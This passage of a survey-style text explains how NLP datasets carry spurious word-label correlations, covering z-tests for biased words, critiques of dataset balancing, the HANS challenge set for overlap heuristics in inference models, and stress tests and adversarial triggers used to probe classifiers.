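Because even an unbiased dataset will rarely split a word exactly evenly, Gardner and colleagues test whether the observed share is too high to be chance. They compute a z-statistic, the distance from the expected share $p_0$ in units of the standard deviation that an unbiased dataset would have:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $p_0$ is one divided by the number of labels. SNLI has a vocabulary of roughly 28,000 words, so a test at the 1% level would flag about 280 of them by chance even if none were biased. Gardner and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests. This lowers the significance level to about 0.00000036 per word, which corresponds to a z of about 4.96.

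For two labels, setting $\hat{p}$ to its expected value and solving for $n$ gives how many occurrences it typically takes for a habit of a given strength to cross the threshold.

| Probability of rejection, $r$ | Share with the favoured label | Occurrences needed for $z \approx 4.96$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | about 220 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | about 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | about 8,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.513 | about 37,000 |
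| 0.01 | 0.503 | about 970,000 |

The number of examples needed to detect a habit grows with the inverse square of the skew, so halving a weak habit roughly quadruples it. Any habit will cross the threshold if the dataset is large enough, which is why larger datasets show more artifacts. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer flagged words in a random 24% sample of SNLI than in the full set. Cutting a dataset to 24% roughly halves every z-statistic, so a word that scored 8 would score about 3.9 and pass as unbiased, although the writers' habits were the same. Their statement that datasets "increasingly deviate from competency problems" as they grow is therefore true of detectable deviations, but the skew of each word stays the same. It is therefore misleading to compare the number of flagged words in datasets of different sizes.

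The z-statistic also ranks words differently from pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues used. When the labels are equally common, pointwise mutual information ranks words by $\hat{p}$ alone, whereas $z$ also depends on $n$. "Nobody" ranks high on both. Serrano and colleagues counted 2,368 SNLI training examples containing it that are contradictions and 13 that are not, which makes $z$ about 68. But the words with the highest $z$ are "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" for entailment, all very common words with slight skews. With three labels, a word that occurs 100,000 times crosses the threshold if 34.1% of its occurrences have one label, against an expected 33.3%. A high $z$ is good evidence that a skew exists but little indication of its size.

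The test can also flag correlations that nobody would want to remove. Gardner and colleagues applied it to deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb ("We ate spaghetti with forks") or to a noun ("We ate spaghetti with meatballs"), using pairs of a verb and a preposition as features. The pair "have" and "of" was strongly skewed, but they say it is not an artifact, because "of" almost never attaches to "have" in ordinary English, so the pair nearly determines the answer. They needed their knowledge of English to overrule the test.

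### Whether models learn the skews

Flagging a word identifies a correlation in the dataset but doesn't show whether models learn it, so Gardner and colleagues also examined trained models. They used ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, and RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, an older inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. They assigned each word that occurs at least 20 times to the label for which it had the highest z-statistic. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest.

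Gardner and colleagues gave the model each word on its own, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability it gave to the word's label. On SNLI, this average was higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, the difference was 2.2 points for entailment. They attribute the smaller effect to RTE's size, although the two experiments also used different models.

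They chose one-word inputs because swapping words inside real examples would have produced mostly nonsense, but they caution that a model may treat a word differently in context. An empty premise is also unlike anything the model saw in training. The experiment is good evidence that the models learned the skews, but weaker evidence that the skews determine the models' answers to full pairs.

Serrano and colleagues tested models on real examples containing any of the 50 words with the highest z-statistics for each label, leaving out very common function words. They split these test examples by whether the label was the usual one for the word. A model that had not learned the skew should be equally accurate on both groups. If so, the chance of an advantage on the usual labels as large as they found was at most $2.3 \times 10^{-17}$ for RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SNLI and on a set of paired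 questions from Quora. The evidence was mixed for QNLI, an inference dataset made from questions, which had a weaker skew than the other two datasets.

The result does not show how large the advantage was, and part of that advantage may have another cause. Serrano and colleagues point out that examples with an unusual label can be odd or badly written, which would make them harder for any model.

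### Where balancing should stop

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) uses a training set of four reviews to raise the objection that if single words can mislead a model, so can pairs of words.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once under each label, so the set meets the requirement of a competency problem. A model can still classify every review correctly by memorising word pairs, such as "very good" as positive, but it will then misjudge "not very good". The reasoning that makes single words suspect applies equally to pairs and triples. But only the pairs in these four reviews carry information about the label, so balancing the labels for each pair would leave nothing to learn. If the longest text in a dataset has $n$ words, balancing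 every combination of up to $n$ words removes all of the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a level of balancing that is neither too little nor too much.

Serrano and colleagues found the same difficulty in real data. They weighted the training examples so that the total weight of each label would be as even as possible for thousands of words at once. On SNLI, this reduced the average deviation from an even split from 0.057 to 0.040 across 3,866 words, but raised it from 0.059 to 0.122 across 200 randomly chosen word pairs. Models trained on the reweighted SNLI and Quora data still did significantly better on the usual labels, although the evidence was weaker than before reweighting. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models may have relearned the single-word skews through the pairs, but they did not test this directly.

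Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that complete balancing is undesirable. People rarely state all of the context, so readers rely on defaults, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A default is sometimes wrong, but a model that has never learned it cannot use it when the text omits the context. They do not want models to follow defaults blindly, though. When they gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought," it predicted positive sentiment with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence does not say whether the surprise was pleasant. They would prefer a model that abstains or asks when it cannot tell.

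Gardner and colleagues' position withstands some of this criticism. They ask only that single features be uninformative, and the four reviews meet that condition while remaining learnable. The argument about defaults is also much weaker against a test set than against a training set, because leaving a clue out of a test doesn't remove what the model has learned about it. The objection is stronger against the idea that single words mark a natural boundary, and against their claim about training data, which they qualify with "presumably."

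### Uninformative is not the same as safe to ignore

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all correlations alike. Suppose that "the pizza was amazing" is a typical review and that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels. A reviewer could easily dislike pizza but would hardly use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does.

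Eisenstein distinguishes two properties that a feature can have. A feature is uninformative if the label is independent of it, and this independence is the competency condition. The label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the label. He uses an artificial grammar to show that a feature can have either property without the other.

| | Positive | Negative |
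|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

If $\alpha = 0.6$, then 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, so the word "pizza" is informative about sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review doesn't change its sentiment. Eisenstein regards this kind of correlation as the artifact to remove, because the preference for pizza could easily reverse in another set of reviews.

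The opposite combination arises when reviewers praise with "was great" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, and complain with "was disappointing" and "wasn't great" equally often. As in Schwartz and Stanovsky's four reviews, none of these words alone then predicts the label. But adding or removing the negation always flips the sentiment, so a model that ignored the negation would make mistakes. Real reviews are also unlikely to be split so evenly. If satisfied reviewers write "was great" more often than dissatisfied ones write "wasn't great", then "great" predicts a positive review even if no one is biased.

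Eisenstein argues that a correlation between a word and a label is necessary but not sufficient for an artifact, and that someone who knows the task must decide which correlations are harmful. A z-test can still produce the list of candidates. The causal criterion, which asks whether the label should be invariant to the word, has a limit in NLI. Changing "sleeping" to "running" in a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so the label is not invariant to "sleeping", even though the word's link with contradiction in SNLI comes from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. A word can therefore have a legitimate effect on the label and also an inflated correlation with it.

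### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with this overlap with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let $Y(X_i = x_i)$ be the label an example would have if its $i$-th feature were $x_i$, and let $c$ be the rest of the text.

$$\mathrm{PN} = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\; c,\; Y = y\big)$$

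$$\mathrm{PS} = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\; c,\; Y \neq y\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if another suitable word replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that putting the feature into an example with a different label would produce the label. Joshi and colleagues average both over contexts and call a feature spurious to the degree that its PS falls short of 1. They admit that this definition, taken strictly, makes almost every feature in language spurious, so in practice they look for a low PS.

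A director's name in a film review has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), since neither removing nor adding it changes the sentiment. Negation in NLI has a low PS but a high PN. If the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", the label is contradiction, and nobody can determine that without knowing whether "not" is there. A model should ignore the director's name but must use the negation together with the rest of the sentence. Checking that predictions stay the same when a word changes is a fair test for names, but it would penalise a model that handles negation correctly.

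Whether a feature is irrelevant or necessary also helps predict what balancing the labels can achieve. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to the end of some MNLI hypotheses as an irrelevant feature, and used word overlap between premise and hypothesis as a necessary one. For each feature, they trained RoBERTa on one group of examples, such as those with high overlap, and made the three labels equally common in that group. They then tested it on the other group. For "!!", accuracy was similar in both groups. For overlap, a model trained on high-overlap examples did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap was not correlated with the label in training.

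They attribute this to the different skills that the two groups need. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" takes knowledge of synonyms, while inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes knowledge of the world. Their irrelevant feature was an artificial mark that they could add or delete freely, but real irrelevant features are seldom so easy to separate from the text. The result for overlap is more useful because it shows that balancing the labels does not remove a model's sensitivity to a feature that other useful features depend on.

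Gardner and colleagues allow a model to learn from "not" in combination with other words, as in the four reviews. But Joshi and colleagues point out that when a feature really affects the label, examples containing it may not be split evenly between labels in the true task. The expected share $p_0$ in the z-test may then be the wrong baseline, and part of a skew may come from the task itself.

One practical response is to ask separately whether a feature should be useful and whether it should be enough. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, do this with usable information, which measures how much better a given type of model predicts the label when it sees the input than when it sees nothing:

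$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the type of model, and the two $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ terms are the lowest average losses, in bits, that such a model can reach without and with the input. In a collection of tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text carried 0.649 bits. A list of offensive words on its own carried 0.563, or 87% as much. Zhang and colleagues think such words should be informative but not sufficient. The dataset passes the first test. The full text adds 0.086 bits to the list, so the dataset passes the second test if the threshold is 0.01 bits but fails if it is 0.1. Choosing the threshold means judging how much of the task one kind of word should be allowed to explain.

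Developers train large language models to give better answers using datasets that record which of two responses people prefer. In these datasets, the difference in length between the responses often predicts the choice. Zhang and colleagues call this an artifact and suggest that it could explain why GPT-4 favours longer texts when it acts as a judge. But some longer answers are preferable because they contain more information, so the correlation alone cannot show how much of the preference for length is a fault.

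## Testing an inference model for word-overlap and syntactic heuristics

In NLI, a premise often, but not always, entails a hypothesis that reuses its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same words, but neither entails the other. A model that predicts entailment from word overlap alone can still score well on a dataset where such pairs are rare. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models do this. A challenge set contains examples that a model must get wrong if it uses a particular heuristic.

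### Three nested heuristics

HANS tests for three heuristics. Each answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis meets a simple condition.

| Heuristic | Answers entailment when the hypothesis | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | contains only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
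| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The three conditions are nested, because a complete clause is always an unbroken stretch of the sentence, and an unbroken stretch contains only words from the sentence. "The artist slept" is a complete clause in its premise, so it meets all three conditions. "The actor danced" is an unbroken stretch of its premise but not a grammatical unit, because "the actor" belongs to the phrase "near the actor". "The doctor paid the actor" meets only the overlap condition, because its words do not form an unbroken stretch of the premise. A model that follows the overlap heuristic predicts entailment for all three hypotheses, while one that follows only the constituent heuristic predicts it just for "The artist slept".

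### Why MNLI encourages them

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that meet each condition. The overlap counts below include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts.

| Heuristic | Pairs where it gives the right answer | Pairs where it gives the wrong answer | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
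| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A model could get about half of the 261 exceptions right while still using the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can predict contradiction there without knowing anything about word order. This leaves 128 exceptions among 392,702 training pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" paired with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". McCoy and colleagues suspect that the crowdsourcing method, rather than any one genre, caused the shortage, and that any NLI dataset written the same way would have it.

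The pairs that support the heuristics are also rare. Only 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs have complete overlap, so a rule limited to those pairs cannot account for much of a model's accuracy. A looser rule, under which entailment becomes more likely as the sentences share more words, would apply to far more of the data. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests such a rule by labeling the pairs with the most overlap as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and those with the least as neutral. The rule's F1, averaged over the labels, was 56.95% on the unfiltered data, against about 33% for random guessing. Filtering reduced it to 39.66% on the hard version of the dataset but only to 54.09% on the normal version.

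### How HANS is built

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the thirty templates. One template puts a prepositional phrase after the subject of the premise and makes the noun in that phrase the subject of the hypothesis, as in the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran".

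McCoy and colleagues also tried to prevent models from passing or failing for unrelated reasons. If the set paired "The student read the book" with "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis simply because books do not read, so they chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction. Other pairs depend on how a verb can be used. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model that had seen "believed" only with a noun after it would have had little basis for learning this. They therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each relevant construction. They also kept the categories separate, so that no overlap example is also a subsequence example and no subsequence example is also a constituent example.

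HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart in its pairs. For example, if a judge helped an actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but most readers would infer that the actor did not, which suggests contradiction. McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring MNLI label and counted both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment. Training the models with those two labels already merged gave similar results.

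A model that always follows the heuristics scores 100% on one half of HANS and 0% on the other. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, so the two halves need separate scores.

### Results for models and people

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: DAM, which compares the words of the two sentences and ignores their order; ESIM, which reads each sentence in sequence; SPINN, which builds its representation from a parse tree; and BERT. The table gives their accuracy on MNLI and on the half of HANS where the heuristics give the wrong answer.

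| Model | MNLI | Overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The MNLI scores match those in earlier work. Nine of the twelve scores on misleading pairs are below 10%, and all are far below the 50% expected from guessing. On the half of the pairs where the heuristics give the right answer, every model scored between 93% and 100%. All the models failed on all three heuristics, although McCoy and colleagues had expected each of the three older designs to favour a different one. SPINN's parse tree seems to have helped a little on subsequences and constituents.

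The failures would mean less if people found the pairs equally confusing. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who did not know the dataset averaged 97%. The crowd average covers 95 people, because McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 others who missed at least one of ten easy control questions.

Some of the subsequence pairs resemble sentences that psychologists use to mislead readers. In an earlier experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so their errors do not follow the pattern the heuristics would produce.

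### What a low score proves

A model that uses one of these heuristics must fail part of HANS, but a model can also fail for other reasons. Inferring heuristic use from failure is safest for DAM, which has no information about word order and so cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor". BERT does have this information, and its scores varied widely within each category. Among pairs where the hypothesis reused the premise's words but did not follow from it, BERT got 0% right when subject and object were swapped and 39% right when the premise contained a conjunction. In one conjunction pair, the premise is "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis is "The actor saw the doctor".

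Part of the 39% may come from a general tendency to reject hypotheses when the premise joins two nouns with "and", rather than from better understanding. BERT also wrongly rejected 23% of the overlap pairs with a conjunction where the answer was entailment, such as the premise "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" with the hypothesis "The secretaries saw the actors". It rejected few hypotheses in the other entailment templates.

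BERT's results on conditional sentences suggest that it follows a narrower rule than the constituent heuristic, accepting clauses from the premise with some exceptions for particular words. For premises like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT rejected hypotheses like "The doctor resigned" about half the time but never rejected ones like "The lawyer danced". It also correctly accepted every clause that followed a word such as "because". BERT had apparently learned something about the words that introduce a clause, but not that "if" also leaves the other clause uncertain.

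The nesting of the heuristics doesn't predict the scores either. BERT did worse on subsequences (4%) than on constituents (16%), although every constituent is also a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence examples they chose may be harder, or that a model may follow a broad rule and make exceptions to it.

McCoy et al. doubt that BERT lacked the grammatical knowledge for the task. An earlier study found that BERT does well at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. They attribute the failure mainly to MNLI. They tested this by retraining the models with examples like those in HANS, an experiment discussed later with the use of counterexamples.

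Editing real MNLI pairs gives more direct evidence that a model uses overlap. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one language model rewrite pairs to remove a surface pattern while keeping the correct label, and had another check the label. They then measured how the edits changed the probability that a fine-tuned classifier gave to the label associated with the pattern. For each of three measures of word overlap, removing the overlap significantly lowered the probability of entailment for both BERT and RoBERTa, by more than three percentage points on average. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the drop is an upper limit on the effect of overlap alone. A human reader checked 50 edited NLI pairs and found that 45 had kept their label.

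In the same study, RoBERTa also correctly classified about 80% of the HANS pairs in which word overlap is misleading. A model can therefore use overlap as evidence of entailment without predicting entailment whenever the words overlap.

### Repeated training runs

The 2019 scores for BERT come from a single fine-tuned model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times to see how much the result depends on chance. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training data, differing only in the random initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

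All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and on average two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Their scores on HANS's misleading pairs varied much more.

| Misleading pairs | Single model in the original study | Mean of 100 runs | Lowest to highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overlap pairs | 16% | 28% | 5–55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 0–66% |
| Conjunction | 39% | 45% | 12–72% |
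| Passive read as active | 0% | 1% | 0–4% |
| All subsequence pairs | 4% | 5% | 1–14% |
| All constituent pairs | 16% | 13% | 3–24% |
| Clause after "if", "unless" or similar | 50% | 41% | 14–70% |
| Clause beside "if", "unless" or similar | 0% | 0% | 0–3% |

As in the original findings, all 100 models did badly on subsequences, on passives and on the clause next to a conditional one. The 0% on swapped subjects and objects was not consistent, as other runs got up to two thirds of those pairs right. Even so, the best run reached only 55% on all overlap pairs, barely better than guessing.

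The repeated runs also provide evidence from MNLI, which answers the objection that HANS's template sentences are too artificial to reveal much about ordinary text. All 100 models mislabeled the same 526 of MNLI's 9,815 development examples, including some that have high overlap but are not entailments. In one, a character leaves one horse and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. McCoy and colleagues regard such examples as further evidence of the overlap heuristic, although the 526 also include examples with debatable labels and others that require counting or world knowledge.

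They suggest that many settings of the model's weights fit MNLI equally well, so that small random differences decide which one training reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that the models that do well on the overlap pairs and those that do badly lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A run's MNLI score barely indicates which basin it ended up in.

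Testing a single fine-tuned model on HANS is therefore informative about that model, but we learn little about the architecture or the training method. Across the 100 runs, the standard deviation on the overlap pairs was 12 points. If two training methods both vary this much, the standard error of the difference between them with three runs each is about 10 points ($12\sqrt{2/3}$), so a remedy that appears to add 10 points could easily have no effect. The subsequence scores are more stable, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so detecting a change there takes far fewer runs.

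### Overlap in paraphrase detection and question answering

Paraphrase detection has the same weakness, since two sentences with the same meaning usually share many words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built the PAWS dataset to test it. They swapped words within sentences and translated sentences into another language and back, then had people judge the results. The dataset has 108,463 pairs with high overlap, only some of which are paraphrases. For instance, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but differ in meaning. Leading models of the time, trained on earlier paraphrase datasets, got less than 40% of the PAWS pairs right, although there are only two possible answers. The earlier datasets contained few pairs with high overlap and different meanings, much as MNLI contains few exceptions to the overlap heuristic.

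A question-answering model can look for the sentence that shares the most words with the question and take its answer from there. Suppose a passage mentions that the Danube flows through Vienna, and the question is "Which river flows through Vienna?" Adding the sentence "The river that flows through Warsaw is the Vistula" does not change the answer, but it can mislead a model that matches words because it closely resembles the question.

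Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added distracting sentences of this kind to passages from SQuAD. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers, fell from 75% to 36% across sixteen published models. When they allowed ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four models fell to 7%. The second result is weaker evidence of a matching heuristic because they searched for the words that would most confuse the models.

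A large drop in performance after adding a sentence shows that a model is easily distracted, but not that word overlap is the cause. A distractor that doesn't resemble the question would be a useful control, since a model that only matches words should ignore it. PAWS isolates overlap better because the sentences in each pair share most of their words, whether or not they are paraphrases.

### Fine-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

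Newer models do better on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, but the improvement is incomplete. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, fine-tuned BERT, DeBERTa-v3 (a later model similar to BERT) and the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table combines these results with those of Ravuru and Srivastava, all averaged over three runs on the misleading half of HANS.

| Model | Study | All misleading pairs | Lowest of the three categories |
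|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ravuru and Srivastava | 5% | 1% |
| BERT | Alavi | 20% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Alavi | 36% | 6% |
| RoBERTa | Ravuru and Srivastava | 50% | 30% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Alavi | 55% | 30% |

A model can score near 50% here without guessing. DeBERTa-v3 scored almost 100% on the pairs where entailment is correct, so nearly all its mistakes are the ones the heuristics predict. Its accuracy on MNLI was 90.2%. Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 87.7% on MNLI, three points above BERT in the same study, but failed nearly all the pairs in its weakest category.

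RoBERTa scores 80.5% on overlap pairs but only 40.7% on constituent pairs and 30.2% on subsequence pairs. It is usually right when the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, but it often wrongly predicts entailment when the hypothesis is a stretch copied directly from the premise. Better pretraining seems to have reduced reliance on word overlap more than on the other two heuristics, though RoBERTa and BERT differ in several ways and comparing them doesn't show which difference matters.

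The two BERT results also show that the score depends on how researchers fine-tune the model. Ravuru and Srivastava used an effective batch of 1,024 examples and half of Alavi's learning rate, which may explain part of the difference between 5% and 20%. The standard recipe for this test is three passes through MNLI, but *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that training BERT for more than ten passes significantly improves its HANS score. HANS results are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same training recipe.

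These are all fairly small models. Alavi also prompted the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without fine-tuning it, and it got 88.9% of the misleading pairs right, although it scored only 73.8% on MNLI. HANS has been public since 2019, so recent models may have seen its examples or templates during pretraining, in which case their scores would overstate how well they handle new sentences.

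## Testing a classifier for single-word cues such as negation

A cue such as "not" is easier to test than word overlap because it appears in one sentence, whereas overlap depends on two. A researcher can append a phrase that contains the word but doesn't change the correct label, insert or delete the word, or build a test set in which the word appears equally often under every label. Each test can mislead in a different way. Negation is especially hard to test because it often does change the correct label, so a model that ignored it would also be wrong.

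### A harmless "not" in one pair

The premise "The museum is closed today because of the storm" entails the hypothesis "The museum is closed today". Adding "and false is not true" to the hypothesis doesn't change the entailment label, because the added statement is always true. The test is whether a model that labels the original pair correctly also labels the longer one correctly.

If the classifier predicts contradiction, it may be treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, although "false" could also be the cause. If it predicts neutral, the negation heuristic is a poor explanation, and the extra words probably counted against entailment because the premise does not contain them. If it still predicts entailment, it passes the test, but so would a model that ignores "not" everywhere.

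Two more hypotheses help separate these cases. The table shows the answers of three invented models. The overlap rule predicts entailment if at least three quarters of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, and neutral otherwise.

| Hypothesis | Correct label | "Not" means contradiction | Overlap rule | Never changes its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is closed today | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |
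| The museum is closed today and true is true | entailment | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| The museum is closed today and false is not true | entailment | contradiction | neutral | entailment |
| The museum is not closed today | contradiction | contradiction | entailment | entailment |

A model that ignores negation passes every harmless edit but fails the test in the last row. Real models also make unrelated mistakes, so one pair is weak evidence, and researchers compare error rates over thousands of pairs.

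### Appended tautologies

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first read 100 errors that one of the best models of the time had made on MNLI. They attributed 13 to negation words and 29 to word overlap. In one of the negation errors, the model predicted contradiction when the premise said that enthusiasm for a Broadway show "dwindles" and the hypothesis said that the show was "no longer enthusiastically attended".

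They then added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set and, in a separate test, "and true is true". Averaged over six models, accuracy on the matched set was 70.5% with no addition, 53.3% with "and true is true" and 47.2% with "and false is not true". The model that was most accurate with no addition dropped the most on the negation test, from 74.2% to 39.5%. People did much better, and their labels for the "true is true" version agreed with the original labels 91% of the time.

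Most of the loss therefore occurs without any negation. The errors also count against the negation heuristic, since the models wrongly predicted neutral more often than before, but not contradiction. Naik and colleagues concluded that lowering the overlap between the sentences had mattered more than adding "not". Without the "true is true" control and the breakdown of errors, the fall of 23 points would have looked like strong evidence of a negation heuristic.

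A model can also pass a negation test by learning to handle only the phrase it uses, rather than irrelevant negation in general. After Naik and colleagues retrained one model on extra examples containing "false is not true", it scored 68.9% on the negation test but only 49.0% when they changed the phrase to "green is not red".

### Single-word triggers

An insertion test can also search for the most damaging word. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single word that, placed in front of any SNLI hypothesis, would push models towards a chosen wrong label. The search starts with a filler such as "the". It then uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which replacement would help most:

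$$\arg\min_{e' \in \mathcal{V}} \; (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L}$$

Here $e$ is the vector of the current word, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all word vectors in the model's vocabulary, and $\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss for the wrong label, averaged over a batch of examples. The search tries the best candidates and repeats. Wallace and colleagues ran it on ESIM and DAM, then tested the words it found on a third model not used in the search, a version of DAM with word vectors from ELMo, an early pretrained language model.

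| Correct label | Word added | ESIM | DAM | DAM with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

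With "nobody" in front, DAM labelled 99.4% of the entailments as contradictions. "Nobody" also has the highest pointwise mutual information with contradiction of any word in SNLI. Wallace and colleagues then chose words that scored high on this measure, without searching for triggers. "No", "tv" and "naked" each cut DAM's accuracy on entailments to below 4%. Word statistics from the training data were enough to find effective triggers, which is good evidence that the models had learned those statistics.

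The size of the accuracy drop is weaker evidence than the direction of the errors, because the inserted word may change the hypothesis's meaning or make it nonsensical. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) includes the triggered hypothesis "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor", which a careful reader might also hesitate to call entailed. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) includes random words as a baseline. In one comparison on SNLI, "sisters" lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 0.6%, and "nobody" lowered it to 0.06%. A model may reject entailment whenever the hypothesis mentions something absent from the premise, which is often reasonable. An insertion test therefore needs random words as a control.

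Accuracy on contradictions fell much less. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment only when word overlap is high, and one fixed word cannot raise the overlap of every pair.

### A balanced test of argument comprehension

Balancing a cue word across the labels avoids strange sentences. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and chooses which of two assumptions, called warrants, connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the alternative is that they all do. BERT's best run reached 77% accuracy, close to the 80% average of untrained people, after training on only 1,210 arguments.

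Niven and Kao measured each cue's coverage, the share of examples in which it appears in one warrant but not the other, and its productivity, the share of those examples in which it marks the correct warrant. "Not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% over the whole dataset. Its productivity was only 52% on the test set, so a model that chose the warrant with "not" and guessed otherwise would score about 52% there. "Not" alone cannot explain the 77% accuracy, and Niven and Kao describe it as the strongest of many cues.

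To measure the cues together, they trained BERT on the warrants alone, and its best run reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two, so they argued that cues account for the full 77%. That sum is shaky because it combines the best scores from separate sets of runs. The median run scored 68% with warrants alone, but only 57% when the reason was added and 50% when the claim was added.

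The balanced test is much more convincing. The dataset's makers had written each alternative warrant so that, with the same reason, it supports the opposite claim. Niven and Kao could therefore add a copy of every example with the claim negated and the other warrant correct:

| Claim | Correct warrant |
|---|---|
| Google is not a harmful monopoly | Other search engines do not redirect to Google |
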